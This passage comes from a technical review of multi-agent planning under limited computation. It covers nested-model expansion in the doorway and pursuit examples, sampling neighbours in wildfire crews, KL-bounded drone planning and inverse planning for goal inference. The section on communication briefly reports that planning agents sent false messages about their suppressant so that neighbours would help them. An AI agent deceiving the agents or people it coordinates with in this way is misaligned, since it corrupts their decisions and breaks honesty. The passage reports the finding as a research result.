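where P is the agent's expected payoff. The time cost rises with the size of the new matrix and the time needed to carry its result up the tree. It also includes an urgency term, which grows without limit as a deadline approaches.

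In the doorway example, the first expansion changes the robot's action from Wait to Go. Going earns 4 if the neighbour waits, and waiting would have earned 0, so the gain is 4 minus the time penalty. An expansion that leaves the action unchanged has a negative gain, because the time penalty still applies and the reward doesn't increase.

The formula compares both actions under the new prediction, and a second expansion shows why. The robot now plans to go and expects a payoff of 4. With one more layer, it predicts that the neighbour will go, so it should wait. Under this prediction, waiting earns 1 and going earns −10, so the expansion gains 11 minus the penalty for the time it takes. A rule that compared only the expected payoffs before and after the expansion would count a loss of 3 and skip it. That would be a mistake, because the neighbour will go whether or not the robot works this out.

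The doorway is a difficult case for the rule because each further layer reverses the action. The gains alternate between 4 and 11, so the robot keeps adding layers until it runs out of knowledge or time, and its final action depends on the layer at which it stops.

The agent also has to estimate the gain before expanding a model. It looks up the strategies the method produced in similar situations, averages them, and calculates the gain as if that average were the new prediction. It then expands the model with the highest expected gain and repeats until no model's expected gain exceeds a threshold, which Vidal and Durfee set at zero.

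Averaging can make a useful expansion look worthless. Suppose the neighbour went in two of five similar situations. The average prediction is a 40% chance of going, which is above the 4/15 threshold, so the robot would still wait and the expansion's expected gain would be zero, even before accounting for the time it takes. But an expansion almost always predicts a definite action. If the stored cases are a good guide, there is a 60% chance it will predict that the neighbour waits, in which case the robot gains 4 by going. The expansion is therefore worth 2.4 on average.

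Vidal and Durfee justified the shortcut by arguing that similar predictions usually lead to similar actions, but predictions close to a threshold where the best action changes can lead to different ones. They did suggest setting the cutoff for expanding a model slightly below zero, so that the agent could expand models that offer no immediate gain. This would help here if the extra computing time did little harm.

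### Four predators and a prey

Vidal and Durfee tested the rule on the pursuit task, in which four predators try to surround a prey on a square grid. All of them move at the same time, and no two can occupy the same square. The predators succeed if they occupy all four sides of the prey or trap it against a wall. Each predator's payoff depends on how much closer it gets to the prey and on how many of the four quadrants around the prey contain a predator, so it does better if the group spreads out.

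With five moves for each predator and four for the prey, every matrix has 2,500 entries. A predator that searches one level has a single matrix. A second level adds three, one for each of the other predators, and each matrix leads to three more at the next level, so a four-level search has 40 in total.

| Method | Average matrices expanded | Average steps to capture or surround |
|---|---|---|
| Full search, 1 level | 1 | never captured |
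| Full search, 2 levels | 4 | 23.4 |
| Full search, 3 levels | 13 | 22.4 |
| Full search, 4 levels | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective search | 4.2 | 18.5 |
| Greedy rule | none | 41.97 |

The greedy predators moved towards the prey without considering one another. The selective predators needed about one more step than those that searched four levels, but expanded roughly a tenth as many matrices. They finished about five steps sooner than the predators that searched two levels, which expanded almost as many matrices as they did. These figures are averages over 20 or more runs.

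Which search takes less total time depends on how long an expansion takes. If each expansion takes 3% as long as a move, Vidal and Durfee's formula gives a total of 38 time units for the four-level search and 21 for the selective search. The four-level search is faster only if an expansion takes less than about 0.2% as long as a move. The formula leaves out the time predators spend choosing what to expand. Vidal and Durfee argue this time is small, because looking up a strategy is much quicker than simulating 2,500 outcomes.

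Vidal and Durfee did much of the computation before the chase. To fill the table of past strategies, they generated random situations and solved them to three or four levels. They treated all distances greater than two as the same, which kept the table manageable by reducing about 400 billion possible situations to around 3,000. The selective predators could therefore use the results of deep searches to decide where to look, but a robot in an unfamiliar building would have no such table.

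The predators were also easy to model, since all four calculated their payoffs in the same way and each knew this about the others. The prey moved at random, so the predators never faced an opponent trying to predict them. The experiment shows that most of the nested models were unnecessary in this task, but it doesn't show that an agent could identify which models were unnecessary when dealing with unfamiliar agents.

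### Crews that come and go

With 50 agents instead of four, even the second level of the tree has 49 models. The agents may also leave and return, as firefighters do when they run out of suppressant and go to refill. Researchers call a group whose members come and go an open agent system. Chandrasekaran and Eck's *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* uses wildfires to study planning in such groups when the agents cannot communicate. According to Eck and colleagues, earlier planners for open systems had handled at most five agents.

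A firefighting robot has to predict whether its neighbours are present as well as what they will do. Eck and colleagues track presence with a variable inside the model of each neighbour. In the wildfire problem, this variable is the neighbour's suppressant level, which can be full, half full or empty, and a neighbour with none left is away refilling. The problem then grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours, whereas adding a present-or-absent variable for each of 40 neighbours to the physical state would multiply the number of states by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

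A fire's response depends on how many firefighters of each type are fighting it, whoever they are. Helicopters and ground firefighters have different frames because a helicopter is twice as effective, but any two helicopters are interchangeable. The planner can therefore keep only a configuration, which is a count of how many agents with each frame take each action. The largest problem had about 10³⁰ combinations of individual actions but fewer than 10 million configurations.

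### Modelling a sample of the crew

Tracking every neighbour's suppressant still takes time, so each agent models only some of its neighbours. When it joins the crew, it picks a random sample of neighbours from each frame. It predicts their actions using the simplified neighbour model from I-POMDP Lite, which assumes that a neighbour can see the whole physical state. Shah (2019) explains in *Scalable Individual Planning In Open and Typed Agent Systems* that the agents can compute the simplified neighbours' policies in advance and share them.

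Suppose an agent models 20 of a crew's ground firefighters and predicts that 12 will fight the northern fire, 4 will fight the southern fire and 4 will be away. It then gives every ground firefighter in the crew a 60% chance of fighting the northern fire, a 20% chance of fighting the southern fire and a 20% chance of being away. It randomly draws an action for each of them, counts how many chose each action, and uses these counts, called a configuration, to simulate what happens to the fires. During Monte Carlo tree search, the agent draws a new configuration at each step of each simulated future.

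### How many neighbours to model

Eck and colleagues derived the sample size from the formula for a poll's margin of error. If N neighbours share a frame, the agent should model at least

n ≥ N · m / (N − 1 + m), where m = (t / 2e)²

Here e is the largest acceptable error in the proportion of neighbours taking an action. The value t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 2 for 95% confidence. The formula assumes that half of the neighbours take the action, which is when the proportion is hardest to estimate.

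With 50 neighbours, the agent has to model 34 to keep the error within 10 percentage points, or 18 to keep it within 20. Sampling saves more in larger crews. To keep the error within 10 points, an agent with 10 neighbours has to model all of them, but an agent with 1,000 has to model only 90. The formula implies that about 100 models are enough at this error for a crew of any size, although the research group's website, OASYS-MAS, describes the growth as logarithmic, which would mean no upper limit.

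How much error is acceptable depends on the decision. An error of ten percentage points across 50 neighbours is five firefighters, which could determine whether a fire that needs 30 of them shrinks. If the agent expects 45 firefighters at a fire that needs 10, the same error has no effect. Under Vidal and Durfee's rule, the agent would do more computation in the first case than in the second, whereas the sampling formula treats them alike.

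The theorem also assumes that the agent predicts each sampled neighbour correctly. The agent calculates these predictions from its models rather than asking neighbours what they intend to do, as a pollster could. If every model wrongly assumes that the neighbour can see the whole fire, a larger sample won't correct the error. Eck and colleagues studied only the error from sampling and left this kind of error to Hoang and Low's earlier analysis.

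### What the regret bound guarantees

Eck and colleagues also proved a limit on regret, the difference between the best achievable total reward and what the agent earns with its approximate predictions:

regret ≤ 2ε · |C| · R_max · [γ^(k−1) + (1 / (1 − γ)) · (1 + 3γ|Ω| / (1 − γ))]

Here, ε bounds the error in the probability of any one configuration, |C| is the number of configurations, and R_max is the largest reward in a single step. The agent plans k steps ahead, |Ω| is the number of possible observations, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Regret therefore falls to zero as the predicted probabilities become exact.

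The regret bound is too loose to be informative for crews of the size studied. Suppose 50 neighbours each have two possible actions, and the sample suggests an even split, with a possible error of 10 percentage points. The formula for ε then allows an error of about 1,000 in the probability that exactly 25 neighbours take each action, although an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. The regret bound multiplies this figure by the number of configurations, which was at least 15,256 in the experiments. The case for sampling therefore depends on the experimental results.

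### Results with 40 to 50 firefighters

The simulations had five setups, each with 40 to 50 agents. Small, large and huge fires needed at least 10, 20 and 30 agents working together, and putting them out gave every agent a reward of 20, 40 or 60. An agent lost 100 if it fought a fire that did not exist or tried to fight without suppressant. Refilling took two steps on average. Each agent had 5 seconds to plan, or 20 in the most complex setup.

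Eck and colleagues compared their planner with two baselines. The first was a heuristic agent that picked a nearby fire at random whenever it had suppressant. The second, a stronger baseline, planned with full knowledge of the state but assumed that the other agents acted at random. They also tried an earlier I-POMDP method on a version of the simplest setup with only 10 agents, but it had not produced a usable policy after almost a week.

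Over 100 runs per setup, the new planner earned significantly more than both baselines in four setups. In the most complex one, it did about as well as the stronger baseline, whose agents had concentrated on a single fire.

Modelling fewer neighbours improved the results in every setup except the simplest, where the agents had enough time to model everyone. In the other four, sampling let the agents simulate more futures in the same time, which helped more than a precise count did. The agents that sampled also put out more fires with less suppressant.

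In the setup with the most shared fires, part of the improvement came from an accident of sampling. The setup's symmetry gave agents using the stronger baseline no reason to prefer one fire over another, so they behaved randomly and never put out a fire. Agents that modelled only some of their neighbours made slightly biased predictions, which led them to favour one shared fire.

Shah reports that sampling errors also reduced the effects of a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if enough agents act but each would rather leave the work to others. Two robots that both wait at a doorway have a similar problem. A rule agreed in advance, such as fighting the northernmost fire first, would break ties more dependably than prediction errors.

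### When neighbours are not interchangeable

Extrapolation allows neighbours with the same frame to act differently. For example, a sample can represent a crew in which 60% fight one fire and 20% fight another. But extrapolation assumes that each neighbour's action is an independent draw from the same proportions, and this assumption can fail even when the proportions are exactly right.

Suppose 20 ground firefighters can reach only the northern fire and another 20 can reach only the southern fire. All have suppressant, and each fire needs 20 firefighters, so both fires get exactly the number they need. The planner gives each of the 40 firefighters a 50% chance of fighting each fire, so it estimates only a 56% chance that at least 20 will fight the northern one. The agent may then abandon a fire that its neighbours were about to put out. Grouping neighbours by position as well as frame would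 solve this, but each group would need its own sample, so the agent would save less time.

The opposite problem arises if neighbours act together for a reason the planner does not model. Suppose a commander sends all 40 firefighters to one of two fires and is equally likely to choose either. On average, half the firefighters again go to each fire. The planner is almost certain that at least 10 will go to the northern fire, but half the time none will.

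The sampling procedure can also distort the proportions, because firefighters who can reach more fires are more likely to enter the sample. Eck and colleagues consider this an advantage, since these neighbours have the most influence and are the hardest to predict. But the planner gives every sampled neighbour equal weight when it extrapolates, so it will overestimate how many of the crew behave like those in central positions. The theorem's margin of error also assumes that every neighbour is equally likely to be selected, which is not the case here.

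Frames can also change. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes a wildfire contest in which the agents' suppressant capacity and range vary over time. A helicopter with a damaged tank would differ from the rest of its group, and a sample chosen at the start might not include any helicopter like it. Nobody entered the contest's wildfire tracks, so it provided no evidence about how well planners cope with such changes.

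Sampling works for wildfires because the outcome depends on totals, whereas a robot at a doorway has to predict one particular neighbour.

### Asking neighbours whether they are there

The planner can infer that a neighbour has left only from how the fire behaves. If the flames grow when it expected them to shrink, some of its neighbours are probably away. Kakarlapudi, Anil and colleagues describe this inference as slow and unreliable in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Communication in Open Multiagent Systems*, and let agents send messages about their suppressant instead.

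Nested models made communication difficult. A level-0 agent does not model the others' reasoning, so a level-1 agent concludes that sending it a message is pointless. Agents at higher levels reach the same conclusion, so no agent communicates. Kakarlapudi and colleagues solved this by having level-0 agents take messages literally and use them to predict what the sender will do.

In simulations with teams of two or three agents, communication significantly increased rewards in two of three setups. In the third, it reduced rewards because it encouraged all three agents to start with a large fire that needed all of them. If one ran out of suppressant or switched to another fire, the effort failed, and the smaller fires burned out in the meantime.

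The messages were also sometimes false. After the opening steps, they matched the sender's choice of fire more closely than the sender's suppressant level. Each sender expected its neighbours to believe it, so it sent whatever message would lead them to help. A crew that extrapolated from such messages would miscount who was available.

### Simple rules and learned summaries

A planner that models its neighbours should at least outperform a simple rule, and some simple rules are hard to beat. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) reports a wildfire contest with three entries and 256 simulations per policy. The scores of the best two entries did not differ significantly from those of a rule that always fights the smallest fire. Eck and colleagues' heuristic chose fires at random, so their experiments do not show whether sampling would beat this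 stronger rule.

Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, trained a neural network that beats simple rules for choosing a fire in some settings, without modelling individual neighbours. The network summarises the team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of its members' features, then scores each current fire and chooses among them. On a 4 × 4 grid where fires spread and ignited at random and agents left to refill, it earned an average reward of 149, compared with 49 for fighting the smallest fire and 81 for fighting the largest.

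This approach depends on training conditions, while explicit models may not. When Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained the network on a 2 × 3 grid and moved it to a 3 × 3 grid under similar conditions, its average fell to 5, while two older learning methods scored 25 and 27. When they trained it on a 3 × 3 grid and moved it to a 5 × 5 grid, it scored 50 and outperformed the other methods. The network also needs information about every agent and every fire. All of its firefighters share one policy and train together, so the results do not show how it would work with a crew that makes decisions differently.

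## Drones exchanging places: limited computation as closeness to a default behaviour

People with little time to think tend to do roughly what they usually do. A nurse who normally keeps right in a corridor will probably keep right when a robot appears, even if moving left would be better. Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, built a planner for groups of drones on this idea. Each agent has a default policy, which is how it acts before any planning, and its limited computation keeps its final policy close to that default. A drone uses this model to choose its own path and to predict what its neighbours will do.

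### Distance from the default

The planner measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a policy π and a default policy q, it is

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(a) · log₂(π(a) / q(a))

where the sum runs over the available actions. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours actions that are rare under q. With logarithms to base 2, its unit is the bit. At the doorway, a policy of always going is 1 bit from a default that goes half the time, and 3.3 bits from a default that goes one time in ten.

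Each agent maximises its expected payoff while keeping KL(π ‖ q) at or below a limit K. Xu and colleagues interpret K as the amount of computation the agent can use to move away from its default.

### The best policy within the limit

The next step replaces the limit with a price. The agent now maximises

U(π) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ q)

where U(π) is its expected payoff, KL uses natural logarithms, and 1/β is the price of each unit of divergence. A tight limit corresponds to a high price, and so to a low β.

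To find the best π, compare it with a policy ψ that multiplies each default probability by exp(β × payoff):

ψ(a) = q(a) · exp(β · U(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ q(a′) · exp(β · U(a′))

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of ψ, the quantity the agent maximises becomes

(1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ ψ)

The agent's choice of π affects only the last term. Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, the best choice is π = ψ.

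At β = 0 the agent follows its default. As β grows without limit, the agent settles on the action with the highest payoff. If the default is uniform, q cancels out and the formula becomes the softmax rule.

Suppose an agent at the doorway knows that the other robot will wait, so going earns 4 and waiting earns 0. With a uniform default, its behaviour depends on β as follows.

| β | Chance that it goes | Distance from the default (bits) | Expected payoff |
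|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.03 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.47 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.87 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 100% | 1 | 4.0 |

Small departures from the default add the most expected payoff per bit. The first 0.03 bits add 0.4, while the last 0.13 bits add only 0.07.

The default matters as much as β. If the agent goes 10% of the time by default, it goes 14% of the time at β = 0.1 and 86% at β = 1. A uniform default also depends on how the modeller lists the options. If the list has separate options for going through the left and right sides of the doorway, the agent goes two thirds of the time under a uniform default. The predicted chance of going at β = 0.1 then rises from 60% to 75%, although the agent has not changed.

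A default that never goes causes a different problem. The KL divergence from it to any policy that sometimes goes is infinite, so the agent waits at every β, however large the reward for going. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) proposes using the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far probability has to move from one action to another. An action that the default never takes can then carry only a small penalty if it resembles one that the default does take.

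### Why the cost is a logarithm

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derived this cost by assuming that the cost of narrowing down a choice depends only on how probable the outcome was beforehand, changes consistently with that probability, and adds up over successive steps. Only a logarithm meets all three conditions. For example, narrowing eight equally likely routes down to one takes 3 bits, whether the agent does it at once or halves the list three times. Ortega and Braun compare this to squeezing a gas molecule into part of a box, which takes work proportional to the logarithm of the reduction in volume. They had already proposed trading payoff against such a cost in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011).

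Ortega and Braun argue that an agent with limited computation doesn't reason about its limits. It tries options at random until its resources run out and keeps the best one it has found. The formula describes how its choices look to an observer, and β corresponds to the number of options it tries. This account is their answer to an apparent paradox: an agent that maximised its payoff subject to a limit on computation would have to solve a harder problem than a perfectly rational agent, which has no such limit.

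At the doorway, an agent that draws options from a uniform default and keeps the best will go unless every draw is Wait. It goes 50% of the time with one draw, 75% with two and 98% with six, so six draws match β = 1. But the match depends on the payoff. If going earned 0.4 instead of 4, an agent with six draws would still go 98% of the time, whereas β = 1 would predict 60%. Ortega and Braun prove that the two descriptions converge as the number of draws increases. But by then both predict that the agent will nearly always choose the best option, so the proof is little help in describing an agent that has time for only a few draws.

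### Planning for each drone in turn

A drone chooses among flights rather than between two actions, so it can't calculate the probability of every option. Xu and colleagues use importance sampling, which estimates an average under a distribution that is hard to sample by drawing from an easier one and weighting the draws. The planner works as follows:

1. Start with a guess at every drone's policy.
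2. Pick one drone and hold the others' policies fixed. Draw many action sequences from its default policy, each giving its velocity at every step up to the planning horizon.
3. Simulate each sequence and add up its rewards, which penalise collisions and distance from the goal.
4. Give each sequence a weight of exp(β × total reward).
5. Take the weighted average of the sequences as the drone's planned flight.
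6. Do the same for the next drone. A round ends when every drone has a new plan, and the planner runs ten rounds.

The method updates each agent's policy in turn against the others' current policies, which is called iterated best response. The policies usually stopped changing within ten rounds. The result is a Nash equilibrium among agents with limited rationality, in which each agent's policy is the best it can do within its own limit. With uniform defaults, this equilibrium is the quantal response equilibrium that economists already used.

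The sampling steps closely resemble model predictive path integral control, a standard way to plan for a single vehicle. *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (2026) uses it for spacecraft that pursue or evade each other. There, the researchers give the planner a forecast of the opponent, such as "it will coast" or "it will flee at full thrust", whereas iterated best response calculates the forecast itself.

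Averaging can fail when there are two good routes. If the weight is split equally between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, the average flight heads straight for the obstacle. At the doorway, an average of Go and Wait would make the robot creep into the opening.

### One drone with a different β

In the simulations, each drone had to swap places with the one directly opposite, 6 metres away. Straight paths would all have crossed in the centre. The default policy was uniform over the permitted velocities, and every drone knew the others' values of β.

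Xu and colleagues varied one drone's β from 0.01 to 0.13 and set β to 0.05 for all the others. They ran each simulation 50 times, with groups of six and eight drones. With a lower β than the others, the drone took a longer path, and at 0.01 it climbed to avoid them. At 0.05 it flew about as far as they did. With a higher β it took a shorter path, and at 0.13 it flew almost straight while the others moved aside. A high β generally helped more in the larger group.

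The planner used 500,000 samples for every drone in this experiment, whatever its β, so it did as much computation for the drone that made a detour as for the one that flew straight. The experiment therefore shows the effect of following a default more or less closely, which might or might not result from a lack of computation. The researchers nevertheless concluded that agents can exploit neighbours with less computing power and avoid those with more.

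The agent with the higher β doesn't always get the right of way. Suppose the robot at the doorway has β = 1, its neighbour has β = 0.1, and each knows this. Under iterated best response, the neighbour ends up going 60% of the time and the robot less than 1% of the time. The robot earns 0.56 on average and the neighbour earns 2.33. The robot has to give way because the neighbour barely responds to what it does. If both had β = 0.1, each would earn −0.68, so the robot's higher β benefits both of them, but it benefits the neighbour more. Whether a more rational agent can take advantage of a less rational one therefore depends on the payoffs.

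### More rational, but with too few samples

Xu and colleagues also gave all the drones in a group the same β and varied the number of samples. Groups with a higher β flew shorter distances when there were many samples, but longer distances when there were few. The plans needed more samples to settle when β was higher or there were more drones.

The weights may explain this. Suppose the total rewards of two sampled flights differ by 50. At β = 0.01, the better flight has 1.6 times the weight of the other, so both contribute to the plan. At β = 0.13, it has about 665 times the weight, so the plan is almost a copy of that flight. A flight made of random velocities is likely to be jerky and indirect, and a small sample may contain nothing better.

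An engineer can use this result to choose a β that suits the available processor. The result also shows that β and the amount of computation are separate settings in the algorithm. The number of samples determines the amount of computation, and β determines how strongly the plan depends on the best samples.

### Flights with four and six drones

The physical tests used Crazyflie 2.1 drones, which are about 9 centimetres across, in a space of 4.2 × 5.4 × 2 metres with a motion-capture system. The planner treated each drone as a half-metre cube to allow for downwash and control errors, and used β = 0.1 and 300,000 samples for every drone. A separate controller followed the planned paths.

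In one test, four drones flew past four obstacles to a shared goal area, and one of them passed over a 1.5-metre-high obstacle through a gap no taller than its safety cube. In the other, six drones in two groups swapped places without colliding. Xu and colleagues describe both flights as representative and consistent with the simulations, in which drones in groups of four, six and ten all stayed more than 0.25 metres apart.

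The flights show that real drones can follow the plans. They don't test the predictions about neighbours with limited computation, because the same planner generated every drone's path using the same β.

### What β measures

Unlike β, a limit in bits does not depend on the scale of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times larger, a limit of 0.03 bits would still allow the agent at the doorway to go 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues define the agent's limitation in bits but set β directly in their experiments, so their value of 0.05 can be interpreted only together with their penalties for collisions and distance.

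Fixing β also fixes how much payoff the agent must gain for each further bit it moves from its default, but doesn't cap how far it can move. With β = 0.1, an agent facing a robot that waits has 4 points at stake and moves 0.03 bits from its default. If the robot goes instead, the agent has 11 points at stake and moves 0.19 bits, more than six times as far. This may suit a person who concentrates harder when a collision is possible, but a processor with a fixed capacity can't compute more because more is at stake.

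The same penalty appears in work unrelated to limited computation. When people train language models, they use it to keep a model close to a trusted reference model. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) studies games in which every player has such a penalty. An observer who sees an agent stay close to its default cannot tell whether it lacked the time to find something better or had a reason to stay there.

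*Thermal Min-Max Games* (2026) gives each player its own version of β, but lists limitations that this alone does not capture, including limited depth of reasoning, mistaken beliefs and explicit limits on computation. Modelling a neighbour that can examine only ten moves requires a search budget, as in models that researchers have developed for chess players. The KL penalty is better suited to modelling habits, and it predicts precisely how much payoff it takes to change them.

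### What the drones must know about each other

*Bounded Rationality for Multi-Agent Motion Planning and Behavior Learning*, an early version of the drone work, reported pilot results in which a robot learned its neighbours' sub-optimal behaviour. In the 2022 simulations, the drones were given one another's β from the start. A robot that encountered an unfamiliar agent would have to estimate that agent's β, as some driving planners do during an interaction. An error in the estimate could change the robot's decision, as in the earlier doorway example with a level-1 neighbour.

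Xu and colleagues also assume that the game has only one equilibrium. At the doorway, this is true if both robots have a β below about 0.28. With β = 0.1, each robot goes 44% of the time, whatever the starting point of the calculation, and they collide 19% of the time. With β = 1, there are three equilibria, and the order of the updates determines which one the planner finds. If the calculation starts with each robot going 50% of the time, the robot that updates first faces a high risk of collision and switches to waiting. The other then switches to going, and further rounds strengthen this pattern.

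Two robots that run the calculation separately could therefore reach incompatible plans. Both will wait if each updates itself first, and both will almost certainly go if each updates the other first. The position exchange probably has several equilibria too, since the drones could all veer left or all veer right. A shared planner avoids the conflict, but a robot and a nurse do not have one.

No people took part in the simulations or flights, so the experiments provide no evidence that human choices follow the formula or that a person's habits would make a suitable default policy.

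### Learning the default

A uniform default wastes samples because most random flights are not useful. In *Coordination of Bounded Rational Drones through Informed Prior Policy*, Pushp, Xu and Liu (2023) replaced the uniform default with a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a drone flying alone to a goal in a space without obstacles. Because this policy could be a poor guide elsewhere, they added random noise so that the samples would cover other routes. More noise helps in unfamiliar surroundings but requires more samples.

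Scores range from 0 for a uniform policy to 1 for an expert plan computed from a very large number of samples. A single drone with the learned default reached 0.84 with 10 samples, while one with a uniform default needed more than 20 to reach the same score. For five drones sharing a space with obstacles, 400 samples gave a score of about 0.8 with the learned default and half that with the uniform one. In the most crowded space, the scores fell to about 0.5 with the learned default and 0.2 with the uniform one.

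Pushp and colleagues then mixed drones with uniform defaults and drones with learned defaults in the same group. All had β = 0.1, so they differed only in their defaults. As more drones received the learned default, those that still had uniform defaults also performed better. The researchers suggest that well-informed drones leave their neighbours fewer possibilities to search and may guide them in the right direction. However, they ran each simulation only ten times and say that the effect needs further study.

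In a flight test, two drones had to swap places, and the gap between them fit only one at a time. The drone with the learned default took the gap, and the other went the long way round. In another test, drones with learned defaults got through a narrow passage, while those with uniform defaults failed because the planner drew too few samples for them.

The learned default reduces the computation needed for planning, but it requires a drone to know more about its neighbours. The algorithm needs every agent's default policy as well as its β, which the simulations again assume is known. This is reasonable for drones that run the same software. To plan around a nurse, the robot would need data on how people normally move through that corridor.

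The change also weakens the link to the original limit. The new planner adds samples from the default to the current plan, then repeats this with the updated plan. Each update stays near the plan it started from, but after several updates the final plan can be much further from the default than it would be if the formula were applied once.

### Other games with a cost for leaving the default

A drone designer has to invent the default behaviour, but for cars it can be learned from recorded traffic. In *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games*, Lidard, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a model of human driving as each car's default and added a KL penalty for departing from it. They proved that the game has a single equilibrium if the motion is linear, the costs are quadratic and the default is a normal distribution. For realistic driving, their method solves a series of such simplified games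 and finds only an approximate equilibrium, which may be one of several. It keeps distinct manoeuvres on separate branches, so it doesn't average a left turn with a right turn. With about four vehicles, it could replan ten times a second.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning*, varied the penalty so that agents follow the default more closely near an obstacle or another agent. This amounts to lowering β from 2 to 0.2 as the danger increases. They tested the method on position exchanges like the drones'. With two agents, varying the penalty made almost no difference. With 20, they counted 4 collisions, compared with 6 for the same method with a fixed penalty and 12 for a planner that assumed the others would keep a constant velocity. The difference between the varying and fixed penalties is small, and β here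 is a safety setting that the designer chooses rather than an estimate of any agent's computing power.

Some games penalise players for learning about the situation instead of for departing from a fixed default. In *An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025), the penalty is based on mutual information, which measures how closely players' actions depend on the circumstances. A neighbour who keeps walking because looking up from their phone takes effort would fit this model. Like any equilibrium, the solution assumes that each player correctly anticipates how the others will behave.

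*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar weighting to simulated city driving and lets the car adjust it while driving. A neural network predicts five possible paths for each nearby vehicle, which serve as the default. In each of ten rounds, the planner multiplies each path's weight by exp(c × reward), where c is a confidence value between 0 and 1. If a vehicle's actual movement fits the network's prediction better than the reweighted prediction, c falls and the planner stays closer to the default. Because the weights carry over between rounds, ten rounds with unchanged rewards have the same effect as one round with c ten times as large.

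On 30 demanding lane changes among simulated drivers trained to behave like people, this planner scored 70.0 out of 100. A simpler planner, which chose from the same kind of candidate paths but assumed other vehicles would keep a constant velocity, scored 63.4. On a random selection of ordinary driving situations, the simpler planner scored higher, at 89.5 against 86.5.

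## Key collectors and chess players: inferring how much an agent plans from its mistakes

A search budget limits how many possibilities an agent examines before it acts. It represents limited computation more literally than β or the distance from a default does, because the modeller runs the neighbour's planning procedure and stops it early. An observer can also use inverse planning to infer an agent's goal and how much it planned from the moves it made.

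### Why a short search differs from noise

Suppose an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind two locked doors. Each key opens one door and is then used up. The agent has one key and should collect two more, but it looks only a few steps ahead. Opening the first door brings it closer to the gem, so it uses its key there and can never get past the second door. It would probably repeat the mistake if it still looked only a few steps ahead.

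The softmax rule can't easily reproduce this behaviour, because it ties the probability of an action to the action's true value. Suppose losing the gem lowers the score by 10 points and wasting a step lowers it by 1. With β = 1, an agent choosing between the right move and the wrong door would open the door about once in 22,000 times. With β = 0.1, it would do so 27% of the time, but it would also choose wrongly 48% of the time when the mistake would waste only one step. An agent with a short search can go to the wrong door without wasting any steps on the way.

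### A planner that stops, acts and plans again

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built an observer that infers the goals of such agents. In their model, an agent follows its current plan until the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. It then draws a random budget, the number of states it may examine, and searches for a way to extend the plan. The average budget in the main experiments was 38 states.

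The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* gives each state s a score f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c(s) is the cost of reaching the state and h(s) estimates the remaining cost to the goal, and always examines the lowest-scoring state next. The noisy version instead picks state s with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/γ), so a larger γ makes the search more random. When the budget runs out, the agent adopts the path to the last state it picked.

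In the gem maze, h measures distance as if there were no doors. A state beside a locked door can therefore look promising, and a short search may end there before revealing that the agent needs another key. Only the planning is random. The agent carries out its plan exactly, so a few steps can be strong evidence of the plan and the goal behind them.

### Inferring the goal with a particle filter

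The observer needs the probability of each goal g given what it has seen:

P(g | observations) ∝ P(g) · Σ P(plans | g) · P(observations | plans)

The sum runs over every series of partial plans that the agent could have made, which is far too many to list. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), approximates it with a particle filter, a limited set of weighted hypotheses called particles:

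1. Draw a goal for each particle and give all particles the same weight.
2. At each new step, check whether the particle's plan covers the agent's situation. If it doesn't, extend the plan by running the agent's own noisy search with a random budget.
3. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if the agent were following that plan.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the unlikely ones.
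5. For difficult cases, try changing some particles, either by switching to a goal near the agent's current position or by replanning from about the point where the hypothesis and the observed path diverged.
6. Add up the weights of the particles that share each goal.

Because the agent plans only a little at a time, the observer needs to run only a short search when a hypothesis calls for one. This takes less time than the usual methods, which work out how to reach every possible goal before the agent moves.

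In one test, an agent picked up a key, walked past the door to a red gem, ignored two other keys and opened the first door to a blue gem, which put the blue gem out of reach. SIPS ruled out red when the agent passed the red gem's door and settled on blue when the agent turned towards the door it mistakenly opened. A softmax observer still gave red the highest probability after the agent had used its key. Another method, which is based on the assumption that the agent can always still reach its goal, reverted to equal probabilities for all three gems.

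### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Their version of it assumed softmax choice. The table gives results after the observer had seen three quarters of each path.

| Task | True goal ranked first: SIPS | Softmax observer | Seconds per step: SIPS | Softmax observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67% | 92% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
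| Keys and gems, 3 goals | 74% | 33% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling with blocks, 5 goals | 91% | 56% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Cyberattacks, 20 goals | 87% | 5% | 28 | 1,069 |

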